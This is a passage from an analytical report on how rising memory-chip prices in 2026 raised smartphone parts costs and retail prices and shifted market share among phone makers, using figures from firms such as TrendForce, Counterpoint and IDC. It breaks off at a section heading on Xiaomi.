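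In early September, TrendForce's *Memory Costs Drive Up iPhone 18 Series BOM* (2026) put the memory cost of the same model nearly 400% higher than a year before, or almost five times as high. If memory started at 10% of the parts cost, a fivefold increase would raise its share to 36% and the total parts cost by 40%, close to the August estimate. Counterpoint's figures also support that starting share, putting memory at just over 10% of the parts cost of the iPhone 17 Pro Max, according to MacTech's *Apple's average smartphone DRAM reached almost 10GB in December 2025* (2026).

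TrendForce expected Apple to accept a lower margin instead of passing on the full cost. A week later, Apple launched the iPhone 18 Pro at $1,199, and prices across the range rose less than analysts had expected in IDC's *iPhone Event* (2026). Android makers have less margin to give up. TrendForce warned that some of their cheap and mid-range models were already selling for less than they cost to make.

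TrendForce also expected memory to exceed 40% of the iPhone's parts cost in the first half of 2027. If other parts' prices don't change, memory prices would have to rise another 29% to reach that share, or about 9% in each of the three quarters to mid-2027. That was plausible in August, after mobile DRAM contract prices had risen by 8–13% in the third quarter. It has looked less certain since November, when TrendForce forecast smaller increases for general-purpose DRAM in 2027.

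### Why the estimates differ

Estimates of memory's share range from about a quarter to two-thirds, even within the first half of 2026.

| Firm | Phone | Quarter | Memory's share of parts cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrendForce | smartphones in general | 1Q26 | 30–40% |
| Counterpoint | under $200 wholesale | 1Q26 | 43% |
| Counterpoint | $400–600 wholesale | 1Q26 | 25% |
| Omdia | under $400 | 1Q26 | nearly 60% |
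| Omdia | under $99 | 1Q26 | over 64% |
| Counterpoint | mid-priced | 2Q26 | 40% |
| IDC | low end | 2Q26 | over 65% |
| TrendForce | iPhone 18 Pro, 256GB | 3Q26 | about 34% |

Timing explains some of the differences between these estimates. Memory prices rose so fast that a share from January was out of date by June, and memory's share of the cost of Counterpoint's mid-priced phone went from 25% to 40% in a single quarter. But timing can't explain why Counterpoint and Omdia were so far apart on cheap phones in the same quarter. Memory would have to cost 1.9 times as much to raise its share from 43% to 59%, and the firms' price data differ by far less. Omdia reported that DRAM and NAND prices rose by more than 80% in the first quarter, and Counterpoint's estimates imply a rise of 87% for its cheap phone.

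The amount of memory could explain much of the gap. If Counterpoint's cheap phone had 8GB of DRAM and 256GB of storage instead of 6GB and 128GB, and memory cost rose in proportion to capacity, memory would make up about 55% of its parts cost. Counterpoint's configurations may not be typical. TrendForce expected most entry-level phones in 2026 to have about 4GB of DRAM, and high-end phones to settle on 12GB while 16GB became rarer. By the same rough method, if Counterpoint's flagship had 12GB of DRAM and 256GB of storage, memory would make up 31% of its parts cost in the second quarter instead of 41%, which is much closer to the iPhone's 34% in the third quarter.

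The firms' estimates also differed before most of the price rise. Omdia put memory at 32% of the parts cost of phones under $400 in the third quarter of 2025, according to Android Authority. In December, IDC still put it at 15–20% for a mid-range phone. If memory prices triple, a 32% share rises to 59%, which is Omdia's figure for the first quarter, but a 20% share rises only to 43%. Each firm's estimates are therefore more useful for tracking changes over time than for comparing with another firm's.

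IDC's figures point to a larger increase in total cost than Counterpoint's. In *Global Smartphone Shipments Fall 6.7% in Q2 2026* (Popal, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), Nabila Popal said that memory costs had risen by nearly 300% in a year and made up over 65% of the parts cost at the low end. If other parts' costs were unchanged, those figures imply that memory started at about 32% of the parts cost and that the total nearly doubled. If memory prices also quadrupled for the phones Counterpoint covers, its 70% increase would imply that memory's share rose from 23% to 55%. The estimates may differ because Popal's "low end" includes cheaper phones.

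TrendForce's *Memory Price Surge Intensifies Retail Pricing Pressure* (2026) has a smaller inconsistency. It put the contract price of 8GB of DRAM plus 256GB of storage at roughly three times that of a year earlier, and memory's share of the build cost at 30–40%, up from a historical 10–15%. If other costs stayed the same, tripling the price would raise the share to only 25–35%. Part of the difference is that phones now have more memory. The average phone had 8.4GB of DRAM in December 2025, up from 7.4GB a year before, according to Counterpoint figures reported by MacTech. If storage grew at the same rate, the range becomes about 27–38%.

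Most of these calculations assume that the other parts stay the same, which became less realistic as makers looked for savings. In March, Counterpoint expected memory to reach 36% of the parts cost of a mid-priced phone in the second quarter, but it later estimated 40%. An 80% rise in memory prices would have produced only 37.5% if the other parts had cost the same. Cutting the cost of those parts by about 10% could explain the difference, and Counterpoint found that makers were fitting fewer high-end processors and cameras in mid-priced phones. Such cuts raise memory's share of the cost even though they make the phone cheaper to build.

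Two makers can also pay different prices for the same memory. TechInsights' *Preliminary Q1 2026 Smartphone Shipments* (2026) described Transsion and Realme, which sell mostly cheap phones, as heavily exposed to DRAM prices on the open market, while some larger Chinese makers had preferential supply. An estimate based on contract prices will be too low for a company that has to buy some of its memory at a higher spot price. It will temporarily be too high for a company that stocked up before prices rose, because a maker with three months of DRAM in stock can build phones in July with chips it bought in April.

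## Price rises, smaller memories and dropped models

When parts cost more, a phone maker can accept a lower margin, raise the price, fit less memory or stop selling the model. The best choice depends mostly on how long the cost increase lasts and how many buyers would pay more.

In the previous section's example of a $150 phone, the parts cost $100 at the end of 2025, assembly, transport, tax and the shop's margin add $42, and the maker keeps $8. Suppose $29 of the parts cost is memory: 6GB of DRAM and 128GB of storage. If memory prices rise by 87% in the first quarter of 2026 and 80% in the second, as Counterpoint Research's estimates imply, that memory costs $54 and then $97.

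The table assumes that shops and taxes take a fifth of any price increase, so the maker receives 80 cents of each extra dollar. It also assumes that cutting a phone to 4GB of RAM and 64GB of storage lowers the cost of its memory in proportion, which is a little optimistic.

| Choice | At 1Q26 memory prices | At 2Q26 memory prices |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the price and the memory | lose $17 per phone | lose $60 per phone |
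| Keep the memory, raise the price to earn $8 | charge $181 | charge $235 |
| Keep the price, cut the memory | earn $5 per phone | lose $21 per phone |
| Cut the memory and raise the price to earn $8 | charge $154 | charge $186 |

Accepting a lower margin makes sense if the maker expects memory prices to fall soon, still has cheaper memory in stock or fears losing customers to another brand. But by the second quarter the parts alone would cost $168, more than the phone's retail price.

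Raising prices works better for expensive phones, partly because many people pay in instalments. Apple (2026) sells the iPhone 18 Pro for $49.95 a month over two years, so a $100 increase adds about $4 a month. A $150 phone that now costs $235 has to compete with better phones from larger brands. In February, IDC said that most makers that focus on cheap phones planned to cut specifications or sell more phones above $200, but that demand at those prices was limited in emerging markets.

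The maker of a $150 phone can offset rising memory prices for one quarter by fitting less memory. After that, even the smaller amount is too expensive, and there is little left to cut.

Dropping the model makes sense if too few people will pay $186 for a phone with less memory than the old one had at $150. It can even make sense while the phone is still profitable, if the maker can't get all the memory it wants. A phone that earns $8 with 6GB of DRAM brings in $1.33 per gigabyte. If a $600 phone earns $60 with 12GB, it brings in $5 per gigabyte, so the maker should use its memory there for as long as it can find buyers. (These profits are invented, but the ranking holds whenever the expensive phone earns more per gigabyte.)

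### Price rises in China

Xiaomi was already charging more in October 2025, when it launched the K90 under its cheaper brand, Redmi. The version with 12GB of DRAM and 256GB of storage cost 2,599 yuan, 100 yuan more than the previous year's K80, according to heise online's *Xiaomi CEO*. Other versions went up further, by as much as 400 yuan over the equivalent older model, according to Caixin's *In Depth* (2025).

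Customers complained, and Xiaomi's president, Lu Weibing, replied that the company "cannot change the trend of global supply chains". Lu then cut the price of the 12GB/512GB version from 3,199 yuan to 2,899 yuan for the first month, as ProPakistani's *Xiaomi Defends Redmi K90 Price Hike Only to Offer Discount in China* (2025) reported. At full price, buyers paid 600 yuan more to double the storage.

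The next increases also affected phones already on sale, which normally get cheaper as they age. Early in 2026, supply-chain sources told Chinese media that Oppo and its brand OnePlus, Vivo and its brand iQOO, Xiaomi, and Honor were preparing increases for March. TechNode reported that this would be the industry's broadest collective price rise in nearly five years.

Oppo announced its increase on 10 March, to take effect on 16 March. It covered the A and K series and OnePlus phones, but not the more expensive Find and Reno series, according to CnTechPost's *Oppo, OnePlus announce price hikes for older phone models* (2026). In the notice, which 9to5Google translated, Oppo blamed "rising costs of several key mobile phone components", including storage. Oppo gave no amounts, but a shop employee in Beijing told reporters that prices had gone up by 200–500 yuan. GMT8 Press' *Storage prices "soar"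 as the mobile industry welcome a wave* (2026) gives the example of the Oppo K13 Turbo, whose starting price rose by 500 yuan, or 28%, to 2,299 yuan.

Vivo followed on 18 March and also cited the cost of chips, according to Caixin (2026). iQOO changed some of its prices at about the same time. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, lists Honor among the makers that announced increases during the year.

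Xiaomi waited until 3 April to announce price changes for three Redmi phones, to take effect on 11 April. Wei Siqi, who runs marketing for Xiaomi in China, said that memory costs had risen much faster and further than expected and that the company had to adjust prices to keep supply normal, as reported in CnTechPost's *Xiaomi raises some smartphone prices as memory chip costs surge* (2026). Only the K90 Pro Max got a higher list price, up 200 yuan to 4,199 yuan. Xiaomi kept the standard prices of the Turbo 5 and Turbo 5 Max but ended a Spring Festival discount, so buyers paid more (Gizmochina, 2026).

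In a larger round of increases on 2 August, Xiaomi added 300 yuan to the price of each of six Redmi models and 300–500 yuan to its flagship Xiaomi 17 series. Bùi (2026) pointed out in *Xiaomi raises smartphone prices by up to 13% in China* that the six Redmi phones use processors from two suppliers, so a cost specific to one of them is unlikely to explain the increases.

Bùi counted the August increase as Xiaomi's second of the year, while a shop clerk quoted in The Standard called it the third. The price of the ordinary K90 fits the clerk's count. Just before the August increase, it was 2,799 yuan, 200 yuan above the launch price, although the K90 wasn't part of the April announcement. Xiaomi must have either raised its price separately or ended an introductory offer. After the August increase, the phone cost 19% more than at launch.

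In late October Xiaomi launched the K100, the K90's successor, at a list price of 3,499 yuan for 12GB of memory and 256GB of storage. It sold for 2,999 yuan during the Double 11 shopping festival. TecStudio's *Redmi revela que custo de memória subiu 5,5 vezes* (2026) reported that Redmi's product manager, Hu Xinxin, said memory costs had gone up 5.5 times in a year and cited outside data that put 12GB of DRAM with 256GB of storage at nearly 2,000 yuan.

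If 2,000 yuan is 5.5 times the old cost, the memory for this phone now costs about 1,640 yuan more. The list price is 900 yuan above the K90's launch price, which covers a little over half of that increase. The festival price is only 400 yuan above it, which covers about a quarter. Xiaomi may pay less for memory than the prices in the outside data, but it probably also gave up some margin.

Xiaomi also removed the K100's telephoto lens to offset costs, according to 中华网's *REDMI K100发布 万级大电池诚意价格2999元起* (2026), while giving the phone a larger screen and a much larger battery. A government subsidy could bring the festival price down to 2,549 yuan, slightly less than the K90's unsubsidized launch price, so Chinese buyers didn't necessarily pay the whole increase.

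### Samsung and Apple

Samsung makes its own memory, but its phones also became more expensive. In January 2026 Roh Tae-moon, the head of its consumer devices business, said higher component prices would "affect both shipment volumes and the market". Asia Business Daily's *Galaxy S26 Expected to See First Price Hike in Over Three Years* noted that the company had kept its flagship prices unchanged since the Galaxy S23 in 2023.

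On 26 February, the day of IDC's forecast, Samsung launched the Galaxy S26 at $899 and the S26 Plus at $1,099 in the United States. The top model, the S26 Ultra, kept its old US starting price. Arise News reported a 4.7% increase for the basic S26, while Hvylya reported that the new phones started at $100 more than their predecessors. These reports can both be right because Samsung no longer offered a 128GB version. The 4.7% figure implies an old price of about $859, which would be for the S25 with 256GB of storage. The cheapest S26 therefore cost about $40 more than an S25 with the same storage, but $100 more than the cheapest S25.

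Won-Joon Choi, the chief operating officer of Samsung's mobile division, attributed the higher prices to the memory shortage, other materials and tariffs. The increases in South Korea suggest that memory mattered a good deal, because the version with the most storage went up the most. The S26 Ultra with 1TB cost 418,000 won (about $290), or 20%, more than its predecessor, according to TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Lifts Galaxy S26 Ultra 1TB 20% on Memory Costs* (2026). The basic S26 went up by 8.6%.

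Apple was the only major phone maker to keep its prices stable in the first half of 2026, according to the research firm FDM CCS Insight, cited in Mobile News' *Memory crunch set to wipe 12 per cent off smartphone shipments*. But in June Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, told the Wall Street Journal that the company had tried to shield its customers and that "the situation has become unsustainable" (quoted in Brome, 2026, *Apple Prepares to Raise Prices Due to Memory Chip Crunch*).

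A week later, on 25 June, Apple raised the prices of Macs by 15–20% and iPads by 15–25% but did not raise iPhone prices (Fortune, 2026). Apple said in a statement, "We have never seen a component price increase this much, this quickly." In *Apple blames inflationary effect of AI for price hikes*, Ortutay (2026) reported that IDC's Nabila Popal had expected smaller increases and now thought the next iPhone Pro models might cost as much as $200 more. Apple was also looking for cheaper memory. Axios' *Why the memory chip boom is a problem* cites reports that Apple was in talks with Chinese suppliers, some of them on a Pentagon blacklist.

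Apple raised iPhone prices on 9 September. The iPhone 18 Pro started at $1,199 and the Pro Max at $1,299, each $100 more than the model it replaced. Apple also added $100 to the price of each of the four older iPhones it still sold, as MacRumors' *Apple Raises Prices of iPhone 16, iPhone 17, iPhone Air* (2026) reported. That returned the iPhone 16 to its 2024 launch price of $799.

Apple usually takes $100 off the previous year's basic iPhone in September (Smith, 2026, *iPhone 18 Pro Vs. iPhone Duo*). If it had done so this time, the iPhone 17 would have cost $699 instead of $899. Part of that $200 difference may reflect Apple's release schedule more than the memory shortage, because there was no basic iPhone 18 yet to replace the 17.

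The table covers phones that were already on sale when their prices went up.

| Phone | Date in 2026 | Old price | New price | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oppo K13 Turbo | 16 March | 1,799 yuan | 2,299 yuan | 28% |
| Redmi K90 Pro Max | 11 April | 3,999 yuan | 4,199 yuan | 5% |
| Redmi K90 Pro Max | 2 August | 4,199 yuan | 4,499 yuan | 7% |
| Redmi Turbo 5 | 2 August | 2,299 yuan | 2,599 yuan | 13% |
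| Redmi K90 | 2 August | 2,799 yuan | 3,099 yuan | 11% |
| Xiaomi 17 | 2 August | 4,499 yuan | 4,799 yuan | 7% |
| Xiaomi 17 Pro Max | 2 August | 5,999 yuan | 6,499 yuan | 8% |
| iPhone 17e | 9 September | $599 | $699 | 17% |
| iPhone 16 | 9 September | $699 | $799 | 14% |
| iPhone 17 | 9 September | $799 | $899 | 13% |
| iPhone Air | 9 September | $999 | $1,099 | 10% |

Apple added $100 to every older iPhone, and Xiaomi added 300 yuan to every Redmi model in August. A flat increase raises the price of the cheapest phone by the largest percentage.

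### Comparison with Counterpoint's forecast

In March 2026, Counterpoint expected prices to rise by about $30 on cheap phones and by $150–200 on some flagships. Most flagships have gone up by less, though Samsung's 1TB Ultra in South Korea is an exception. The increases were $100 for the iPhone 18 Pro, up to $100 for the S26 and S26 Plus in the United States, and about $45–75 for the Xiaomi 17 series in August. Samsung set its prices before memory prices rose steeply in the second quarter, so the S26 is a weak test of Counterpoint's forecast.

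Some cheaper phones went up by more than $30. Oppo raised the price of the K13x by up to 400 yuan, or about $58, according to Notebookcheck's *Oppo, OnePlus, and Vivo officially announce smartphone price increase in China*. It raised the K13 Turbo by about $73, but that phone had cost around $260 before the increase, so it isn't a good guide to phones at $100 or $150.

Counterpoint also projected that new phones launched in China after March would cost 15–25% more on average than 2025 models (Financial News, 2026). The K100's festival price was 15% higher than the K90's launch price, and its list price was 35% higher. Whether the K100 fits the projection depends on how many people buy it at a discount.

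### Less memory and fewer cheap models

A price comparison understates the increase if the new phone has less memory. In IDC's example, a phone goes from 12GB of memory and 256GB of storage to 8GB and 128GB. This would cut the combined cost of memory and storage by about 41% if the storage originally cost four-fifths as much as the DRAM, as Counterpoint estimated for mid-priced phones. That would offset a 69% rise in memory prices. Mobile DRAM prices rose by more than that in the second quarter of 2026 alone, so many makers had reason to both cut the memory and raise the price. Ekta Mittal, an analyst at FDM CCS Insight, said in August that consumers were "paying more for lower-specification devices".

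In May TrendForce said that mid-range phones were going back to 8GB of DRAM, compared with 12GB in most high-end phones and about 4GB in entry-level ones. Yet it expected the average phone made in 2026 to have 8.5GB, 10% more than in 2025. The average can rise while individual models get less memory because makers are phasing out phones with 2GB or 3GB and producing fewer cheap phones.

Suppose the industry makes 100 phones: 40 with 4GB of memory, 40 with 8GB and 20 with 12GB. The average is 7.2GB. If it makes only 20 of the 4GB phones the next year and changes nothing else, the average rises 11% to 8GB, although no phone has more memory than before and the industry uses 11% less in total. If a quarter of the 8GB phones also drop to 6GB, the average still rises by 8%.

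Much of the growth may also have happened before 2026 began. TrendForce's forecast implies an average of about 7.7GB for 2025 as a whole, but Counterpoint put the average at 8.4GB in December 2025. If the two firms measure it in roughly the same way, TrendForce's 8.5GB for 2026 means the average hardly changed after December.

Low-memory phones are the clearest case of makers withdrawing cheap models, but it is hard to tell which models were withdrawn and when, because a maker can let a phone sell out and never launch a successor without announcing anything. TecStudio reported in October that industry sources expected some makers to discontinue whole lines of phones and tablets because margins had become so thin.

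### AI features on the phone

An AI model that runs on a phone has to fit into DRAM alongside the operating system and any open apps. A small language model with 3 billion parameters, the numbers it learns in training, takes up about 1.5GB if the phone stores each one in 4 bits. A phone with 12GB of DRAM can manage that, but one with 4GB has little room left for anything else.

IDC's analysts warned in February that smaller memories would limit which AI models a PC can run and how much text or other data those models can handle at once. Phones have the same constraint. TrendForce expected phone makers to work with app developers to reduce memory use and to rely more on cloud services. Features that move to the cloud need memory in a data centre instead, which adds a little to the demand behind the shortage.

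Apple already divides AI work between the phone and its own servers. Some server-based features have daily usage limits, and Apple plans to charge for additional use. If other makers do the same, buyers of phones with less memory could have to pay separately for AI features that phones with more memory would run at no extra charge.

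## What the record average price measures

In December IDC forecast that the average smartphone would cost $586 in 2026, 28.7% more than in 2025 (Baburajan, 2026, *Global Smartphone Market to Crash 12.6% in 2027*). None of the eleven price increases in the previous section's table was that large, and ten were 17% or less. The average can rise faster than the prices of individual phones because it also depends on how many phones of each kind makers ship.

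### Price and mix

If each price tier has a share s of shipments and an average price p, the average for the whole market is the sum over all the tiers:

average selling price = s₁p₁ + s₂p₂ + … + sₙpₙ

The average price rises if phone prices rise or if expensive phones make up a larger share of shipments. Analysts call the second effect a change in mix. Suppose makers ship five phones at $100 and five at $500, and the next year they ship three fewer of the $100 phones. The average rises from $300 to about $386, even though neither phone's price has changed.

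| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Phones at $100 | 5 | 2 |
| Phones at $500 | 5 | 5 |
| Average price | $300 | $386 |
| Revenue | $3,000 | $2,700 |

The average rises by 29%, although no phone costs more than before.

Changes in price and mix can also move the average in opposite directions, as in an IDC forecast that Zou (2022) reported. In 2022, 5G phones made up 54% of shipments and averaged $616, while 4G phones averaged $176, for an overall average of $413. IDC expected the 5G share to reach 79% in 2026, which would have raised the average to $524 if prices had stayed the same. But IDC also expected both kinds to get much cheaper, so it forecast an average of $373 for 2026.

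The rise to the $523 average price that IDC forecast in February 2026 could have come almost entirely from a change in the mix of phones sold. The forecast implies that the 1,260 million phones shipped in 2025 averaged about $459. If all 171 million phones under $100 disappeared, and those had cost $75 on average, the remaining 1,089 million would average $519, close to IDC's forecast of 1,098 million phones at $523. IDC also expected losses in other tiers and some price rises, but the $523 average alone is weak evidence of how much more any particular phone would cost. Lamba linked the increase to makers shifting towards models with higher margins, which is a change in mix.

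### How much of the rise to 2027 is mix

IDC's December forecast puts the average price at $682 in 2027, up $227 from about $455 in 2025. 凤凰网's *14年来首次！2027年全球手机出货量跌破10亿部* (2026), a Chinese news report on the forecast, attributes the increase to makers passing on costs and cheap phones losing share. In the forecast, shipments fall from 1,267 million to 953 million over the two years. Shipments of phones under $200 fall from 533 million to about 180 million, and their share of the market falls from 42% to 19%.

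Separating the two effects requires the average price of phones under $200. IDC's tiers for 2025 put an upper limit of $150 on it, which would have been the average if all 171 million phones in the lowest tier had cost $100, the next 189 million or so $150 and the remaining 173 million $200. More realistic tier averages of $75, $125 and $175 give an overall average of $125, so $120 is a reasonable assumption.

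Phones above $200 must then have averaged about $699 in 2025. With the 2027 shares and the 2025 prices, the overall average would be:

0.19 × $120 + 0.81 × $699 ≈ $590

The change in mix therefore adds about $134, or 59% of the rise, and higher prices within the tiers add the other $93. The share due to mix doesn't depend much on the assumed $120 price for cheap phones. It would be 63% at $100 and 54% at $150. Valuing the change in mix at 2027 prices, with cheap phones still at $120, has a larger effect, raising the share to 71%.

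The main flaw in this estimate is that phones can change tier. If a maker raises the price of a phone from $180 to $220, the phone leaves the cheap tier, and the calculation counts the price rise as a change in mix. IDC's figures suggest this will happen often. Between 2025 and 2027, the number of phones above $200 grows from 734 million to 773 million, even though the market shrinks by a quarter. Some of the extra 39 million may go to people who wanted a cheaper phone but couldn't find one, while others are probably much the same phones as before at a higher price.

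The next table treats repriced phones as cheap ones, assuming that they cost $170 in 2025.

| Phones repriced from under to over $200 | Rise due to mix | Rise due to price |
|---|---|---|
| None | $134 (59%) | $93 (41%) |
| 39 million | $113 (50%) | $114 (50%) |
| 100 million | $79 (35%) | $148 (65%) |

The last row, in which prices rise by 28%, is probably near the upper limit, since 100 million is more than half of all the phones that cost $150–200 in 2025. But the first row implies that prices rise by only 16% over two years, which looks too low. Gangwar reported that IDC expects every major brand to raise prices by 10–30%, and many had already raised them in 2026.

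Dividing the market into iPhones and all other phones avoids the problem, because a price rise can't move a phone from one group to the other. Popal and colleagues expected Apple to ship 247.4 million phones worth just over $261 billion in 2025, or about $1,055 each. That implies an average of about $310 for all other phones. IDC expects Apple to ship almost the same number in 2027, which would raise its share of the market from 19.5% to 25.9%. At 2025 prices, that shift would add about $48 to the average, or 21% of the rise. This is best read as a minimum for the effect of mix, since it leaves out the shift from cheap to expensive phones among Apple's rivals.

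A third to a half is therefore a better estimate of the share due to mix than the three-fifths from the simple calculation. Most of the uncertainty comes from the number of repriced phones, which IDC's price tiers don't show.

Reports on the December forecast disagree about an earlier IDC figure of 285 million phones under $200. Gangwar calls it a forecast for 2026, while Baburajan, 凤凰网 and GeekRadar call it the previous forecast for 2027. The later year is almost certainly right, and the split above doesn't use the figure. IDC cut its 2027 forecast for all phones by 72 million between August and December. If the 285 million also dates from August, IDC cut its forecast for phones under $200 by 105 million and raised its forecast for phones above $200 by about 33 million, which would be another sign of repricing.

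### Units, average price and revenue

When shipments fall by 12.9%, the average price has to rise by 14.8% to keep revenue level (1 ÷ 0.871 = 1.148). IDC's February forecast had it rising by 14%, which is nearly enough:

0.871 × 1.14 = 0.993

Rounding in the 14% can explain why this gives a decline of 0.7% instead of IDC's 0.5%.

By December, IDC expected the average price to rise much faster than shipments fell. It forecast that 14% fewer phones would ship in 2026 and that the average price would rise 28.7%. A rise of 16.3% would have been enough to keep revenue level. The table combines the shipments and average prices from that forecast.

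| Year | Phones shipped | Average price | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1,267 million | $455 | $577 billion |
| 2026 | 1,090 million | $586 | $639 billion |
| 2027 | 953 million | $682 | $650 billion |
| 2028 | 982 million | $685 | $673 billion |

Losing cheap phones can raise the average price but can't raise revenue, as the example with ten phones shows. At $120 each, the 533 million phones under $200 brought in about $64 billion in 2025. They were 42% of all phones but only 11% of revenue. Losing 353 million of them cuts revenue by about $42 billion. For revenue to reach $650 billion in 2027, the remaining phones have to bring in about $115 billion more than in 2025, which requires higher prices, buyers moving to better models, or both.

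The record average price does not mean that phone makers earn more. IDC's revenue figures include the cost of parts, and much of the additional money goes to memory makers.

### Whether the average is a record

IDC's claim holds before adjusting for inflation. The highest earlier average in IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Continue to be Impacted by Slowed Demand* (2022) is $425, for 2011. The 2025 average of about $455 was already higher, so almost any increase in 2026 would have set a record.

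The claim does not hold for 2026 after adjusting for inflation. The annual table in *Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers (CPI-U)* gives an average US index of 224.939 for 2011, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2026) gives 337.511 for October 2026. Prices rose 50% over that period, so the 2011 figure of $425 equals about $638 in October 2026 dollars.

The other averages in the table come from IDC's later announcements. TelecomTV's *Worldwide smartphone volumes will remain down in 2018 before returning to growth* quotes the 2017 average, and IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Expected to Decline 1.1% in 2023* (2023) gives the averages for 2019 and 2022. The adjustment uses monthly indexes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

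| Year | IDC's average | In October 2026 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | $425 | $638 |
| 2017 | $313 | $431 |
| 2019 | $334 | $441 |
| 2021 | $388 | $483 |
| 2022 | $415 | $479 |
| 2025 | $455 | $477 |
| 2026 (forecast) | $586 | about $590 |

February's $523 was about 15% below the 2011 average in real terms, and even the December forecast of $586 is about 7% below it. The speed of the change stands out. The average rose by $67 between 2021 and 2025, all of it due to inflation, but in 2026 it rises by almost a quarter in real terms.

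The 2027 average would be a record after inflation if IDC's $682 forecast is right and US prices rise by less than about 7% from their October 2026 level. That seems likely, but IDC has revised its old figures. eWeek's *Smartphone Shipments to Rise 33 Percent in 2013* gives IDC's average for 2011 as $443, which is worth $665 today. Measured against that figure, 2027 would not be a record if US prices rose by 3%. The US index is also an imperfect measure because people buy most smartphones in other countries.

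The average was high in 2011 because cheap smartphones were still uncommon. In November 2013, IDC (2013) put the worldwide average at $337, with $531 in North America and $262 in Asia and the Pacific. eWeek attributed the expected decline mainly to demand from emerging markets. The changing mix of phones therefore helped lower the average in those years, as makers added the kinds of cheap phones they are now dropping.

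Quarterly averages need to be compared separately from annual ones. IDC expects an average of $736 in the fourth quarter of 2026, up 42.1% from a year earlier, which implies about $518 in the fourth quarter of 2025. That was already 14% above the average for all of 2025, probably because Apple's new iPhones go on sale each autumn.

### From the average to what a buyer pays

Few people buy a phone at the average price. In the calculation above, the 2025 average of $455 lies between one group of phones at $120 and another at $699. In North America, 60% of the phones shipped in the first quarter of 2026 cost more than $800, according to IDC.

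IDC seems to value phones near their retail price rather than at wholesale, which would lower the average by leaving out the shop's margin and sales tax. Its average of $1,055 for an iPhone is close to the $1,099 US starting price of the iPhone 17 Pro, although buyers who choose more storage also raise the average. Because IDC reports in dollars, a weaker dollar can raise its average without any change in local prices.

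Carriers and shops often reduce the upfront payment for a phone. In 2022, IDC credited trade-in offers and longer payment plans with supporting sales of expensive phones during an earlier period of rising costs. In August 2026, IDC again expected expensive phones to hold up better, partly because long interest-free payment plans are more common in countries such as the US and UK. Buyers without credit must pay the whole price increase upfront.

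People can also keep their phones longer. A $682 phone that lasts four and a half years costs the same per year as a $455 phone that lasts three.

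## Which phone makers lose, which gain and which leave

The shortage has hurt some phone makers far more than others. In the third quarter of 2026, Samsung shipped 6% fewer phones than a year earlier and Oppo shipped 35% fewer, compared with a 22% fall for the whole industry. EconoTimes' *Samsung and Apple Gain Share as Smartphone Shipments Fall* (2026) gives IDC's preliminary figures for the five largest makers. The table's other third-quarter IDC figures are calculated from those and IDC's total. The second-quarter changes come from IDC's *Smartphone Market Insights* (2026), and Omdia's figures come from Semiconductor Today's *Smartphone shipments fall 20% year-on-year in Q3*.

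| Maker | Shipments, 3Q26 | Share | Change from 3Q25 | Change in 2Q26 | Omdia's count, 3Q26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 57.8 million | 22.6% | −5.8% | +8.1% | 57.8 million (−5%) |
| Apple | 57.3 million | 22.4% | −4% | +14.9% | 56.5 million (flat) |
| Xiaomi | 30.7 million | 12.0% | −29.2% | −26.4% | 30.7 million (−29%) |
| Oppo | 25.6 million | 10.0% | −34.5% | −17.1% | 23.4 million (−39%) |
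| Vivo | 19.1 million | 7.5% | −31.5% | −19.6% | 19.3 million (−33%) |
| Others | 64.8 million | 25.4% | about −32% | −13.1% | 67.0 million (about −26%) |
| Total | 255.3 million | 100% | −22.0% | −7.4% | 254.7 million (−20%) |

IDC and Omdia report almost the same total for the quarter, so their estimates of the decline differ because their figures for 2025 differ. IDC's decline implies about 327 million phones in the third quarter of that year, and Omdia's implies about 318 million. Most of their difference over Apple also comes from the 2025 figures. They disagree about Oppo's latest quarter, for which Omdia counted 2.2 million fewer phones than IDC. Counterpoint Research, like Omdia, put the whole market's decline at 20%.

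Samsung and Apple together had 45% of the market in the third quarter of 2026, about 8 percentage points more than a year earlier, according to both IDC's figures and Omdia's preliminary ones, which DoNews reported in *Omdia：2026年第三季度全球智能手机市场下滑20%* (2026). Apple's share rose by 4.2 points in IDC's count even though it shipped 4% fewer phones, because its rivals' shipments fell much more. In the second quarter, by contrast, both Samsung and Apple shipped more phones than a year earlier.

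### What decides a maker's fate

Francisco Jeronimo of IDC said after the second quarter that the crisis "rewards scale, supply relationships and a premium mix", according to ICTbusiness' *IDC Reports a 6.7% YoY Drop in Smartphone Shipments in 2Q26* (2026). Profit margins also matter because they determine how long a maker can wait before raising prices.

How a phone maker fares probably depends most on what share of its shipments are cheap phones. In IDC's December forecast, shipments of phones under $200 fall by 66% between 2025 and 2027, while shipments of more expensive phones rise by 5%. If a maker's shipments in each price tier followed the market, a company that sold only phones under $200 would lose two-thirds of its shipments. One with half its shipments in that tier would lose about 30%, and one with none would grow by 5%. Real makers can do better by moving their customers to more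 expensive models, or worse if those customers buy a Samsung instead.

Shipments of phones under $100, the lowest price tier, fell by almost 60% in the second quarter of 2026, and IDC expected them to fall faster in the second half of the year.

A phone maker's gross margin is the share of its revenue left after the cost of making the phones, but before research, marketing and other overheads. At a 10% margin, a phone that sells for $100 costs $90 to make, so an 11% rise in that cost wipes out the gross profit. At a 40% margin, it would take a 67% rise. Counterpoint estimates that parts for a cheap phone cost 70% more in the second quarter than a year earlier, so a maker with a 10% margin could not absorb the increase.

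Supply agreements matter because a maker can't ship a phone without memory, but an agreement that reserves chips doesn't necessarily fix their price. Apple, for example, seems to have secured mostly the quantity. IDC said Apple secured its memory early, yet TrendForce estimated in September that the memory in an iPhone 18 Pro cost nearly five times as much as in the previous model.

Buying a lot of memory helps a phone maker get such agreements, but phone shipments are a poor measure of how much memory it buys. In the third quarter of 2025, Apple shipped 58.6 million phones and Transsion, a Chinese maker of mostly cheap phones, shipped 29.2 million, about half as many, according to IDC (2025). But the average iPhone had almost 10GB of DRAM at the end of that year, according to Counterpoint, and a typical entry-level phone has about 4GB. If Transsion's phones were typical entry-level phones,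 it bought only about a fifth as much DRAM as Apple. A memory maker deciding which customers to serve first therefore has correspondingly less to lose by disappointing Transsion.

These weaknesses tend to occur together, so it is hard to tell how much each one contributes. Samsung's case helps a little to separate them, because it sells many cheap and mid-range phones but has a reliable supply of memory. It has lost far less than Xiaomi or Oppo. A company can evidently survive selling many cheap phones if it can still get the parts and earns money elsewhere.

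### Xiaomi

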